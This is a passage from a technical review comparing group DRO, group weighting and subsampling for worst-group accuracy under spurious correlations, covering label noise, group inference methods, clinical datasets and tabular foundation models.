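LaBonte and colleagues also combined the two methods, removing some of the common class and then repeating examples of the rare class until the classes were balanced. With the common class reduced to twice the size of the rare one, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for repetition alone. A ratio of three to one worked best on CivilComments, at 77.6%, while removal alone remained best on CelebA, at 74.1%. The combination limits how often training repeats each rare example and keeps more of the common class than removal alone. It could also be applied to groups.

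### Model size and class balancing

In the same study, LaBonte and colleagues varied the size of pretrained networks from 3.4 million to about 100 million parameters. With a suitable form of class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gains reached 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and 40 points among those that did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable form, increasing model size had little effect on worst-group accuracy or lowered it, most severely on CivilComments.

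The effect also depended on the type of network. For ResNets, class balancing increased the benefit of larger models on Waterbirds. On CelebA it raised accuracy at every size but did not change the trend across sizes. Pham and colleagues had studied the same family of networks without balancing. Their finding that size made little difference on CelebA still holds with balancing, but their results on Waterbirds may understate the benefit of size.

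These results differ from the earlier finding that large group-weighted models did worse than small ones. However, LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned whole pretrained networks and balanced only the classes. Pretraining may explain much of the difference, but neither study varied it while keeping the form of balancing fixed.

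## How results depend on group labels

The three remedies use group labels on training examples to set the weights, and group labels on validation examples to choose a model by worst-group accuracy. Either set of labels may be missing or contain errors, and the groups may be badly chosen.

### Labels for training and labels for choosing a model

To separate the two uses, Idrissi and colleagues also chose settings and stopping epochs by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. Mean worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks changed as follows:

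| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% | −15.6 |
| Class-balanced sampling | No | 76.2% | 63.1% | −13.1 |
| Group-balanced sampling | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | −17.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | −10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | −14.9 |

ERM with a group-labelled validation set reached 73.5%, higher than any of the three remedies reached without one. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for choosing a model. Labelling only the validation set also requires fewer labels, since CelebA has 19,867 validation images and 162,770 training images. However, a developer with group labels for the whole training set could set some of it aside for validation, so few developers would have to choose among the three remedies by average accuracy.

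Average accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing a training epoch because rare groups barely affect it. Misclassifying every blond man in the CelebA validation set would lower it by only 0.9 points. When epochs were chosen this way, worst-group accuracy fell least with group subsampling, probably because it is steadier during training with that method, so a badly chosen epoch lowers it less. But it fell by 24.4 points when examples were discarded from the larger classes without regard to groups.

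### Balancing classes instead of groups

Class-balanced sampling draws every class equally often and needs no group labels for training. Its mean of 76.2% was 2.2 to 4.3 points below the means of the three remedies. It trailed group-balanced sampling by about 1.5 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and by 4.5 points on CivilComments.

Class balancing helps on CelebA partly because it triples the share of blond men. On MultiNLI the three classes are already almost equal in size, so class balancing changes little, and its worst-group accuracy of 68.0% is close to the 67.6% of ERM.

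The method is also more sensitive to its settings. The best and fifth-best of the 50 combinations differed by 15.7 points on CivilComments and 8.0 on MultiNLI, compared with 0.6 and 1.7 for group-balanced sampling. Discarding examples to balance the classes gave a mean of 69.6%, below ERM, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it.

### Wrong or unnecessary groups

A developer may have group labels but not know which attribute is spurious. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO in this situation on CelebA. They replaced the person's sex with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four attributes that were not known to be spurious (eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). The five attributes and the label each have two values, which gives 64 groups.

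Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Group DRO therefore kept about five sixths of its gain over ERM. All three networks had a strong L2 penalty, and ERM does far better on CelebA when it is tuned more widely. The experiment also does not show how much of the 7.8-point loss came from the lipstick attribute and how much from the extra groups, because it changed both at once.

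In principle, extra groups are the smaller problem. If a developer splits each correct group into several smaller ones, the original group's loss is a weighted mean of its parts' losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Minimising the worst loss over the small groups therefore limits the loss on every original group.

Replacing the correct attribute weakens this limit. Most blond men would fall into the group of blond people without lipstick, along with some blond women. If blond men make up a share s of that group, and the group's mean loss is L, then

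$$L_{\text{blond men}}\le\frac{L}{s}$$

because losses are never negative. If, for example, a fifth of the blond women wore no lipstick, s would be about 0.23, and the loss on blond men could be more than four times the loss that group DRO measures.

#### What happens to subsampling as groups multiply

Subsampling keeps m × n_min examples, where m is the number of groups and n_min is the size of the smallest group. Splitting every group by another two-valued attribute doubles m but at least halves n_min, so the number of retained examples cannot rise. It stays the same only if the attribute splits the smallest group exactly in half.

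Suppose that a developer starts with the four correct CelebA groups and adds four irrelevant attributes. Suppose also that the rarer value of each attribute occurs in a fraction f of every group, independently of the others. The smallest of the 64 groups then has 1,387 × f⁴ images on average. The effective sample size under group weighting, calculated as before, falls by a factor of (4f(1 − f))⁴:

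| Rarer value of each attribute | Smallest group | Images kept by subsampling | Effective size, weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87 | 5,548 | 20,161 |
| 30% | 11 | 719 | 10,038 |
| 20% | 2 | 142 | 3,382 |

At 20%, subsampling would leave about two images per group. At 10%, the smallest group would probably be empty, so the developer would have to merge or ignore some groups. Group weighting uses more of the data but would give each image in a two-image group a weight of over 1,000.

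Group DRO also keeps all the data, but its convergence bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups. Going from 4 to 64 groups makes the bound at least 16 times as large, so bringing it back to its 4-group value takes at least 256 times as many steps. The 78.9% result suggests that training can go much better than this worst case. Sagawa and colleagues did not train models with group-balanced sampling or subsampling on the 64 groups.

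### Errors in the attribute labels

Even when the attribute is the right one, some of its labels may be wrong. Stromberg and colleagues studied this problem for last-layer retraining. They cite evidence that up to 40% of the class labels people assign to images can be wrong, and they expect similar error rates for attribute labels.

In their model, each attribute label is wrong with probability p, while the class labels are correct. There are two equally common classes and four groups. Each minority group has a share π of the data and each majority group a share of 1/2 − π. The share of the data that appears to belong to each minority group is then

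$$\tilde\pi=(1-p)\,\pi+p\left(\tfrac12-\pi\right)$$

When π is small, the second term soon dominates. With π at 1% and a tenth of the labels wrong, the apparent minority group has 5.8% of the data, and only about 16% of its members really belong there. Balancing gives a quarter of the total weight to each apparent group. The weight that reaches each true minority group is therefore

$$\pi_{\text{balanced}}=\frac14\cdot\frac{(1-p)\,\pi}{\tilde\pi}+\frac14\cdot\frac{p\,\pi}{\tfrac12-\tilde\pi}$$

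The first term covers minority examples with correct labels, and the second covers those that now appear to be in the majority. With correct labels the total is 25%, but it drops quickly when the minority is rare:

| Wrong attribute labels | Weight per minority group, π = 1% | Weight per minority group, π = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1% | 16.7% | 24.1% |
| 5% | 7.0% | 21.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 18.0% |
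| 20% | 2.0% | 14.0% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Stromberg and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, subsampling and weighting have the same worst-group accuracy at every noise rate p. This accuracy falls steadily as p rises and equals that of ERM when half the labels are wrong, because the labels then contain no information about the attribute. The proof assumes a linear classifier with the squared loss, and groups that have the same symmetric shape and differ only in their means.

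They then retrained the last layers of real networks on half of each validation set, after flipping some of the attribute labels. They chose the L1 penalty on the other half, whose labels they left correct. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Data set | Method | 0% wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | Same method with classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Subsampling | 86.1 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 78.8 | 74.5 |
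| | Weighting | 86.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 73.9 |
| MultiNLI | Subsampling | 73.2 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| | Weighting | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 65.1 |
| Waterbirds | Subsampling | 92.1 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 91.4 |
| | Weighting | 90.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| CivilComments | Subsampling | 80.7 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| | Weighting | 81.1 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 81.5 |

As the theory predicts, the two methods lost similar amounts. Balancing on wrong attribute labels still balances the classes, so the last column shows roughly how far they could fall. On MultiNLI, a label error rate of 10% removed nearly all the benefit of group labels. On CelebA, about a third remained at 20%.

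Results on Waterbirds did not change because the backgrounds in its validation set are already balanced, so there was no imbalance to correct with the labels. On CivilComments, balancing the groups was already no better than balancing the classes.

Wrong labels also reduce the benefit of averaging over several random subsets, because averaging removes the variation between subsets but not the error they all share. In a separate experiment on CelebA, averaging ten subsampled classifiers raised worst-group accuracy from 84.1% to 87.3% when the labels were correct, and cut the standard deviation from 3.3 points to 0.5. With 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy rose only from 76.9% to 77.3%, and the standard deviation stayed at about 3 points.

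Stromberg and colleagues did not test group DRO, but the errors should dilute its groups in the same way. If 10% of the attribute labels in CelebA's training set were wrong, the group labelled as blond men would contain about 1,250 men and 2,290 women. Its loss would mostly reflect the women, whom the network classifies well, so group DRO might not give the group much extra weight.

### Errors in the class labels

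A wrong class label does more damage because it changes both the image's group and the answer the network learns. If 10% of the class labels in the Waterbirds training set were wrong and a developer formed groups from them, about 350 landbirds on land would join the 50 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. Any method that favours this group would mainly teach the network that landbirds on land are waterbirds. Group DRO could make this worse, because the loss on mislabelled images stays high until the network memorises them.

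Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, measured the effect on group DRO. They flipped training labels at random and compared it with their own method, which weights individual examples:

| Data set | Method | 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
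| | Optimal transport reweighting | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| | Optimal transport reweighting | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

Their method needs no group labels for training, but it does need a validation set with correct class and group labels. It works in four steps:

1. Build a reference set from the validation examples, with most or all of the weight on minority groups.
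2. Convert the training and reference images into features with a pretrained network.
3. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training distribution onto the reference distribution, where the cost is the squared distance between features. This is an optimal transport problem. Its solution gives each training example a score f_i, which is low if the example resembles the reference set.
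4. Train once by weighted ERM, with weights proportional to exp(−f_i/τ). The constant τ controls how unequal the weights are.

A landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird is far from the waterbirds in the reference set, so it gets a low weight even though its loss is high. With the original Waterbirds labels, the mean weights were 10.2 for waterbirds on land, 6.3 for landbirds on water, 1.9 for waterbirds on water and 0.3 for landbirds on land. The mean for waterbirds on land was about half that group's ordinary weight of 21.4, and the other means were similar to the ordinary group weights, but individual weights varied widely within each group.

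Label errors may also be concentrated in the minority groups. With 60% of the minority labels wrong, the method still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA. A competing method that corrects each label using similar images fell to 7.5% and 63.7%, because most of the similar images in a minority group were also mislabelled.

### How exposed each of the three methods is

Only the experiment on model selection covers all three methods. The changes in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, were:

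| Defect | Group-weighted ERM | Group subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group labels for choosing a model, mean of four benchmarks | −17.2 | −10.4 | −14.9 |
| 64 inexact groups, CelebA | Not compared | Not compared | −7.8 |
| 20% of attribute labels wrong, CelebA, last layer only | −7.4 | −7.2 | Not compared |
| 30% of class labels wrong, CelebA | Not compared | Not compared | −34.5 |

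The rows come from different experiments, so their sizes are not comparable. If the groups are inexact, the calculation above suggests that subsampling would suffer most, because a single tiny group limits how much of every other group it can keep. If class labels are wrong, group weighting and subsampling would probably lose accuracy too, because they would favour the same contaminated groups, but they would not add further weight in response to the high losses of mislabelled examples.

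### Just Train Twice

Several methods replace training group labels with a guess about which examples belong to minority groups. Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues proposed in 2021, bases this guess on the errors of a first model:

1. Train a network by ERM for a small number of epochs, T.
2. Record every training example that it misclassifies.
3. Make a new training set in which each of those examples appears λ times.
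4. Train a final network on this set by ERM.

The method assumes that a briefly trained network relies on the spurious attribute and that its errors are therefore mostly minority examples. After one epoch, the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues had a training accuracy of 86.2% on Waterbirds overall and 7.1% on the worst group. If that group was waterbirds on land, it accounted for about 52 of the roughly 660 errors. It would then make up about 8% of the repeated examples, compared with 1.2% of the training set, but many of the other errors would come from larger groups.

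Idrissi and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy for Just Train Twice of 85.6% on Waterbirds, 75.6% on CelebA, 67.5% on MultiNLI and 67.8% on CivilComments. The mean of 74.1% is barely above ERM and 2.1 points below class-balanced sampling. Just Train Twice has two more settings, T and λ, and tuning them requires group-labelled validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, the method's mean worst-group accuracy dropped by 19.7 points to 54.4%, below ERM.

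The assumption about early errors can also fail. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* shows that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments falls as ERM training continues. The early network is then fairer than the final one, and its errors are a poor guide to the groups on which the final network will do badly. Mislabelled examples cause a further problem, because even a good network's predictions differ from the incorrect labels, and the method would repeat these examples in training.

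### Retraining the last layer with fewer labels

The same paper tested how much the performance of deep feature reweighting depends on group labels. It retrained the last layer on half of the validation set, balancing either the groups or only the classes. The table also includes the paper's own method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF).

| Last-layer method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
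|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Balanced classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| SELF | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| Balanced groups | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Class balancing was enough on Waterbirds and CivilComments. It left a gap of 13 points on CelebA and 6 on MultiNLI.

SELF narrows this gap by finetuning the last layer on a class-balanced set of held-out examples, chosen where the predictions of the final ERM network differ most from those of an earlier version. This disagreement can reveal minority examples regardless of which version relies more on the spurious attribute. On CivilComments, SELF reached 79.1%, while a variant that chose examples the early network misclassified reached 65.8%.

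SELF needs class labels only for the examples it selects, in some cases as few as 20. It still uses group-labelled validation data to choose its settings, but it performed well with 1% of the usual amount (6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA).

A simpler procedure in the paper needs no group labels. It splits the training set in two, trains the network on the larger part and retrains the last layer on the smaller part, balancing the classes both times. Compared with class-balanced training on the whole set, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.4% on Waterbirds, from 66.3% to 73.0% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 77.9% on CivilComments. On MultiNLI it fell from 67.4% to 63.0%. These are the best results from four ways of splitting the data, so they may be slightly optimistic.

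Retraining on data the network had already seen brought almost no gain. Using the held-out part helped, although it was as imbalanced as the rest, and the paper does not explain why.

### Removing harmful training examples

Group subsampling discards majority examples at random. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, instead try to remove only the examples that harm the worst groups. Their method, Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M), first estimates how much each training example i raises or lowers the network's confidence in the correct answer on each validation example. Averaging these estimates over the validation examples in group g gives τ_{g,i}. D3M combines the groups into one score, where ℓ_g is the ERM network's validation loss on group g:

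$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\beta\ell_g}\,\tau_{g,i}}{\sum_g e^{\beta\ell_g}}$$

Every group counts equally when β = 0, much as in group-weighted ERM, and only the worst group counts when β is very large, as in the group DRO objective. Jain and colleagues use β = 1, remove every example with a negative score and retrain.

One test of D3M was to tell young from old faces in a subset of CelebA with 40,000 majority and 10,000 minority images. Balancing the groups would discard 30,000 images, but D3M needed to remove only about 10,000. Many of the images with the worst scores had wrong labels, such as "grey-haired" for people with platinum blond hair.

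A second version, AUTO-D3M, also works without validation group labels. It looks for validation examples whose predictions depend on unusual parts of the training data and treats them as a group. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | CelebA, age | CelebA, hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| AUTO-D3M | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
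| Group subsampling | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

D3M matched or beat both balancing methods on every task. The comparison with group DRO is less reliable, because group DRO scored 72.5% on Waterbirds, 19 points below its original result. Jain and colleagues gave group DRO and the balancing methods the same learning rate and weight decay on each image data set, which may not have suited all of them. D3M also takes a lot of compute, since it averages its estimates over 100 training runs. AUTO-D3M still needed human judgement on MultiNLI, where the researchers inspected the candidate groupings and picked the one that separated sentences with and without negation.

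### Inferring the groups first

Another approach is to infer a group for each training example and then apply one of the three remedies. SSA and GIC, two methods that Jo and colleagues list, do this with group DRO. In their table, SSA has a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, GIC has 86.3% and 89.4%, and group DRO with the true groups has 90.6% and 89.3%. Inferred groups can therefore work almost as well as true ones on these benchmarks. Jo and colleagues expect both methods to share group DRO's vulnerability to wrong class labels, but they did not test this.

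Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *ProME* that methods that infer groups usually do so from one network and then train another, whose features may divide the data differently. Their method infers groups from the network it is training. It averages the features of each class and measures how much closer each example is to its own class's average than to the nearest other class's. It then splits the training set in half at the median of this measure. Examples in the lower half are more likely to conflict with the spurious attribute. A penalty encourages the network to use features that predict the label equally well in both halves.

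The method saves several versions of the network during training and fits a new last layer to each, using group-balanced validation data, before comparing their worst-group accuracies. A version that performs poorly before this step may still have the best features. The method's mean worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels, although the earlier figures come from papers with different protocols.

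Most of these methods therefore move the need for group labels from the training set to the validation set:

| Method | Training group labels | Use of validation group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced sampling | None | Choosing settings |
| Just Train Twice | None | Choosing settings, including T and λ |
| SELF | None | Choosing settings |
| Split training set, balanced classes | None | None |
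| Optimal transport reweighting | None | Building the reference set |
| D3M | None | Scoring training examples |
| AUTO-D3M | None | None |
| SSA and GIC, followed by group DRO | Inferred | Required |
| ProME | Inferred | Fitting the last layer and choosing the network |

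## Comparisons across many data sets, including clinical ones

The four standard benchmarks cover only photographs and short texts, and researchers chose most of the groups in them to expose a spurious correlation. Broader comparisons came slowly. Yang and colleagues count four methods and five data sets in the evaluation by WILDS, the 2020 collection that includes CivilComments. Their own 2023 study compared 20 algorithms on 12 data sets, four of them clinical, and trained more than 10,000 models.

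### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues treat each input x as a combination of core features, which indicate the label, and attributes a, which do not. Bayes' rule then splits the classifier's prediction into three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

They assume that the first factor is the same in training and test data. A spurious correlation distorts the second factor, because an attribute that accompanies one label in training raises the predicted probability of that label. Attribute imbalance also affects the second factor, making predictions less confident for rare attribute values. Class imbalance inflates the third factor for common labels. The remaining kind of shift involves attribute values that never occur in training. A data set can have several kinds of shift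 at once.

In the main comparison, no method had access to the attributes. Methods that normally balance groups therefore balanced classes, and group DRO minimised the loss of the worst class. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on the eight data sets outside the standard four:

| Data set | Kinds of shift | ERM | Weighted loss | Balanced sampling | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
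| CXRMultisite | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 50.1 | 61.4 | 55.0 | 59.2 |
| CheXpert | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7 | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MIMICNotes | Class imbalance | 80.4 | 84.0 | 82.6 | 83.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 67.4 |
| NICO++ | Attribute and class imbalance, unseen attributes | 35.0 | 25.0 | 30.6 | 31.1 |
| ImageNetBG | Unseen attributes | 76.8 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 76.4 |
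| Living17 | Unseen attributes | 27.7 | 27.7 | 31.4 | 31.1 |

Across all 12 data sets, the mean gain over ERM was 4.6 points for DRO, 4.4 for balanced sampling and 3.7 for the weighted loss. CheXpert alone accounted for 60% of DRO's gain, and DRO's mean gain on the other 11 data sets was 2.0 points.

CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are collections of chest X-rays from hospitals in Stanford and Boston. The task on both is to predict whether a patient has any illness, and the groups combine that label with sex and three categories of race. The data sets differ mainly in class balance, with about 90% of images in one class in CheXpert compared with 60% in MIMIC-CXR. Balancing the classes gained over 30 points on CheXpert and lost one or two on MIMIC-CXR. ERM's failure on CheXpert therefore seems to come mostly from the rare class rather than from rare kinds of patient.

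Some of the smaller differences are noise. Living17's classes are equal in size, so balanced sampling should draw examples in the same proportions as ordinary training, yet balanced sampling scored 3.7 points higher. On NICO++, worst-group accuracy is the minimum over about 350 groups with 50 test images each, so a single image can change it by two points.

Yang and colleagues also balanced the training of the features and the final classifier separately. Balancing only the classifier improved accuracy over ERM by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but made no difference under attribute imbalance. Balancing only the features gained 1.1 points under attribute imbalance and slightly reduced accuracy elsewhere. Neither helped with unseen attributes. Last-layer retraining thus suits data like Waterbirds better than data in which one kind of patient is simply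 rare.

The benchmark has no version of group subsampling for whole networks. The closest method is deep feature reweighting, which subsamples for the last layer and had the highest mean of all the methods, 66.2%. When the methods could use the attributes, the three remedies again had no consistent ranking. On the standard benchmarks, group DRO beat the weighted loss by 7.2 points on MultiNLI but trailed it by 8.3 points on Waterbirds. Those figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the models by test accuracy. For image networks, they also tuned only the learning rate, the batch size and each method's own settings, not weight decay.

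#### Choosing models without group labels

Yang and colleagues compared rules for choosing when to stop training, including some that do not need a group-labelled validation set. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels, gave a worst-group accuracy on average 2.4 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 10.2 points below for stopping at the highest overall accuracy. On CheXpert the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points. The large losses that Idrissi and colleagues found without group labels came from selecting models by average accuracy, so class labels alone may provide part of the benefit of group labels. Selection by worst-class accuracy worked less well where the attribute matters more, with gaps of 5.0 points on CelebA and 6.9 on CXRMultisite.

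#### The cost in precision

A high worst-group accuracy can come with many false alarms. On CelebA, the ERM network's precision, the share of people it classified as blond who were blond, was 76.4%. Group DRO with known attributes lowered precision to 61.5% while raising worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%. It also raised calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 3.3% to 8.0%. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off across methods on several data sets. The trade-off matters in medicine, where a false alarm can lead to unnecessary tests and a doctor may rely on the predicted probability.

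### Patient records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested similar remedies on electronic health records. They used the records of 212,140 Stanford patients to predict, at admission, whether each would die in hospital, stay at least seven days or return within 30 days of discharge. They also used the first 48 hours of data to predict deaths in two intensive-care databases, with 21,139 and 30,680 patients.

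They divided patients by sex, by age or by race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time. Unlike the benchmark groups, these do not include the label. The baseline was ERM on all the data, and there were four kinds of alternative:

- a separate model for each subpopulation
- mini-batches with equal numbers from each subpopulation
- settings and stopping points chosen by the worst subpopulation's performance
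- five versions of group DRO

None of the alternatives consistently beat the baseline. In the intensive-care databases, ERM did best overall, in the worst case and for each subpopulation. No alternative improved the readmission model either. In predicting deaths at Stanford, balanced batches improved calibration for Black patients, and separate models improved it for the two youngest age bands. The only gain from group DRO was slightly better calibration for patients aged 75 to 89. The simpler alternatives typically did better than group DRO.

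#### Groups with different outcome rates

Group DRO compares groups by their loss, but loss depends on how common the outcome is as well as on how good the model is. The table shows this for deaths at Stanford. The fourth column is the loss of a model that predicts the age band's true average risk for every patient in it. AUC is the area under the ERM model's ROC curve.

| Age | Patients | Died in hospital | Loss of a constant prediction | AUC |
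|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 24,638 | 0.69% | 0.041 | 0.73 |
| 30–44 | 47,177 | 0.61% | 0.037 | 0.89 |
| 45–54 | 28,847 | 1.79% | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| 55–64 | 37,717 | 2.51% | 0.117 | 0.82 |
| 65–74 | 38,555 | 2.91% | 0.132 | 0.79 |
| 75–89 | 35,206 | 4.08% | 0.170 | 0.73 |

The model ranks patients by risk of death equally badly within the youngest and oldest groups, but deaths are rare among the young, so its loss on them is low. Group DRO would therefore put most of its weight on the oldest patients and very little on the youngest. When Pfohl and colleagues applied group DRO to age bands, performance dropped most for younger patients.

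Of their versions, the one that subtracts the constant-prediction loss from each group's loss before comparing the groups did the least harm, and the one that updates the weights according to each group's AUC did the most. AUC may be too noisy for this purpose because the cohort has only about 170 deaths in the youngest band, of which about 42 would be in the test set. As noted earlier, noisy labels can cause a similar problem for group DRO, whereas fixed group weights do not respond to losses.

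Several features of the study favoured ERM. The study ran group DRO with the learning rate, network size and dropout rate that had worked best for ERM, though group DRO's best settings on the benchmarks were often different. The subpopulations were also large. Even the smallest racial group had 8,189 patients, so the results provide little evidence about how the methods would perform on a group of 50.

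Pfohl and colleagues did not test subsampling, but based on their patient counts, cutting every racial and ethnic group to 8,189 patients would keep only 19% of the cohort and reduce the number of deaths from about 4,500 to about 900. They instead recommend collecting more data on the subpopulations that need better predictions, or recording additional information about each patient.

### Weaker correlations in clinical data

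Yang and colleagues measured the link between attribute and label with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when one determines the other. The table shows this value alongside the share of the training data that group subsampling would keep, calculated from their group sizes.

| Data set | Cramér's V | Groups | Smallest group | Kept by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 4 | 56 | 4.7% |
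| CXRMultisite | 0.32 | 4 | 574 | 0.7% |
| CelebA | 0.31 | 4 | 1,387 | 3.4% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.15 | 12 | 7,846 | 31.0% |
| CheXpert | 0.03 | 12 | 506 | 3.6% |
| MIMICNotes | 0.01 | 4 | 676 | 16.7% |

CXRMultisite is the only clinical data set with a correlation as strong as CelebA's, and that correlation is artificial. The data set combines the two X-ray collections so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from Boston and 90% of the healthy ones from Stanford, which makes the hospital a spurious attribute.

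In the other three sets, a patient's sex or race is only weakly related to the label, so a classifier gains little from using it as a shortcut. Group weights then have little bias to remove but still increase the variance. Subsampling increases it more. On CheXpert it would keep 6,072 images, while cutting only the common class to the size of the rare one would keep about 33,000 and correct the imbalance that seems to cause most of the harm. Group DRO does not require equal weights, which helps when the attribute is harmless, but it can still respond to differences in group difficulty that no weighting can remove.

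### Very small training sets

The reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender covers the opposite case, in which the correlation is strong and data are scarce. For four of their five image data sets, they used 800 training images, with 8 in each minority group. In the symmetric version of each set, two groups each had 49% of the data and the other two each had 1%. In the asymmetric version, only one group had 1%.

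Two of the five data sets are medical. In Camelyon17, the network detects breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, and the colour of an image indicates which hospital it came from. In Follicles, the network predicts the maturity of ovarian follicles, which correlates with their size. Follicles keeps its natural group proportions, with 93 training images in the smallest group. The other data sets are drawings of squares, in which the background brightness is spurious, and two versions of CelebA, one with an added watermark.

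They first trained a small ResNet by ERM from random parameters and then tried to correct it. Worst-group accuracies on test data, in per cent, were:

| Data set | Before correction | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| CelebA smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| CelebA smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
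| CelebA blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| CelebA blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Group DRO did better than deep feature reweighting in seven of the nine settings, with a mean of 48.4% compared with 35.8%. The gap in balanced accuracy was much smaller (71.3% compared with 68.8%), and group DRO led in only five settings.

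Part of the gain was a trade-off against performance on the majority groups. On the symmetric squares, the uncorrected network was almost always right on both majority groups. After group DRO, each of the four groups had an accuracy of at least 50.3% and their mean accuracy was 61.3%, so the two majority groups averaged at most 72.3%. On the asymmetric squares, the network stayed accurate on the majority groups but became less confident.

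Group DRO also needed many more training epochs, often several hundred and sometimes over a thousand, while deep feature reweighting typically needed a few. With so few images, no run took more than two hours.

Delzer and Bender used both group DRO and deep feature reweighting in unusual forms. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but they applied it to one that had often already fitted every training image, so the losses that guide it were close to zero. Deep feature reweighting had the same problem because they used a balanced subset of the training images, usually 32, instead of held-out data. It did best on Follicles, where the subset had 372 images and the network still misclassified some of them. The results therefore show how well the methods correct an already trained network with little data, but they are weak evidence about which one to use from the outset.

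### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN is a newer kind of model that needs no training on the user's own data. It was pretrained on synthetic tables, and it predicts the label of a new row from a table of labelled examples given as context. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) shows that it can still fail on rare groups. In the paper's simulation, two majority groups made up 90% of the context and two minority groups made up the rest. On test data with groups of equal size, TabPFN's balanced accuracy was about 66% and its worst-group accuracy was about 31%.

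In its final step, TabPFN gives each context row an attention weight, and the predicted probability of a class is the total weight of the rows with that label. The median share of weight on rows from the test row's own group was 97% for majority-group test rows and 23% for minority-group ones, so other groups largely determined the predictions for minority rows.

Kim and colleagues corrected this with group DRO. They estimated the groups by clustering the model's internal representations within each class, then trained only the small network that rescales the new row's query vector before the model computes the attention weights. This changed 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. In the simulation, the share of attention weight on rows from the same group rose to 56% for minority rows and fell to 64% for majority rows. The method also had higher average worst-group accuracy than unmodified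 TabPFN across five real tabular benchmarks.

The study does not establish whether group DRO is the best of the three remedies for such models. The counterpart of subsampling would be to put equal numbers of rows from each group into the context. This would require no training, but it would leave only a few rows per group when one group is very small.

### When the data within a group change

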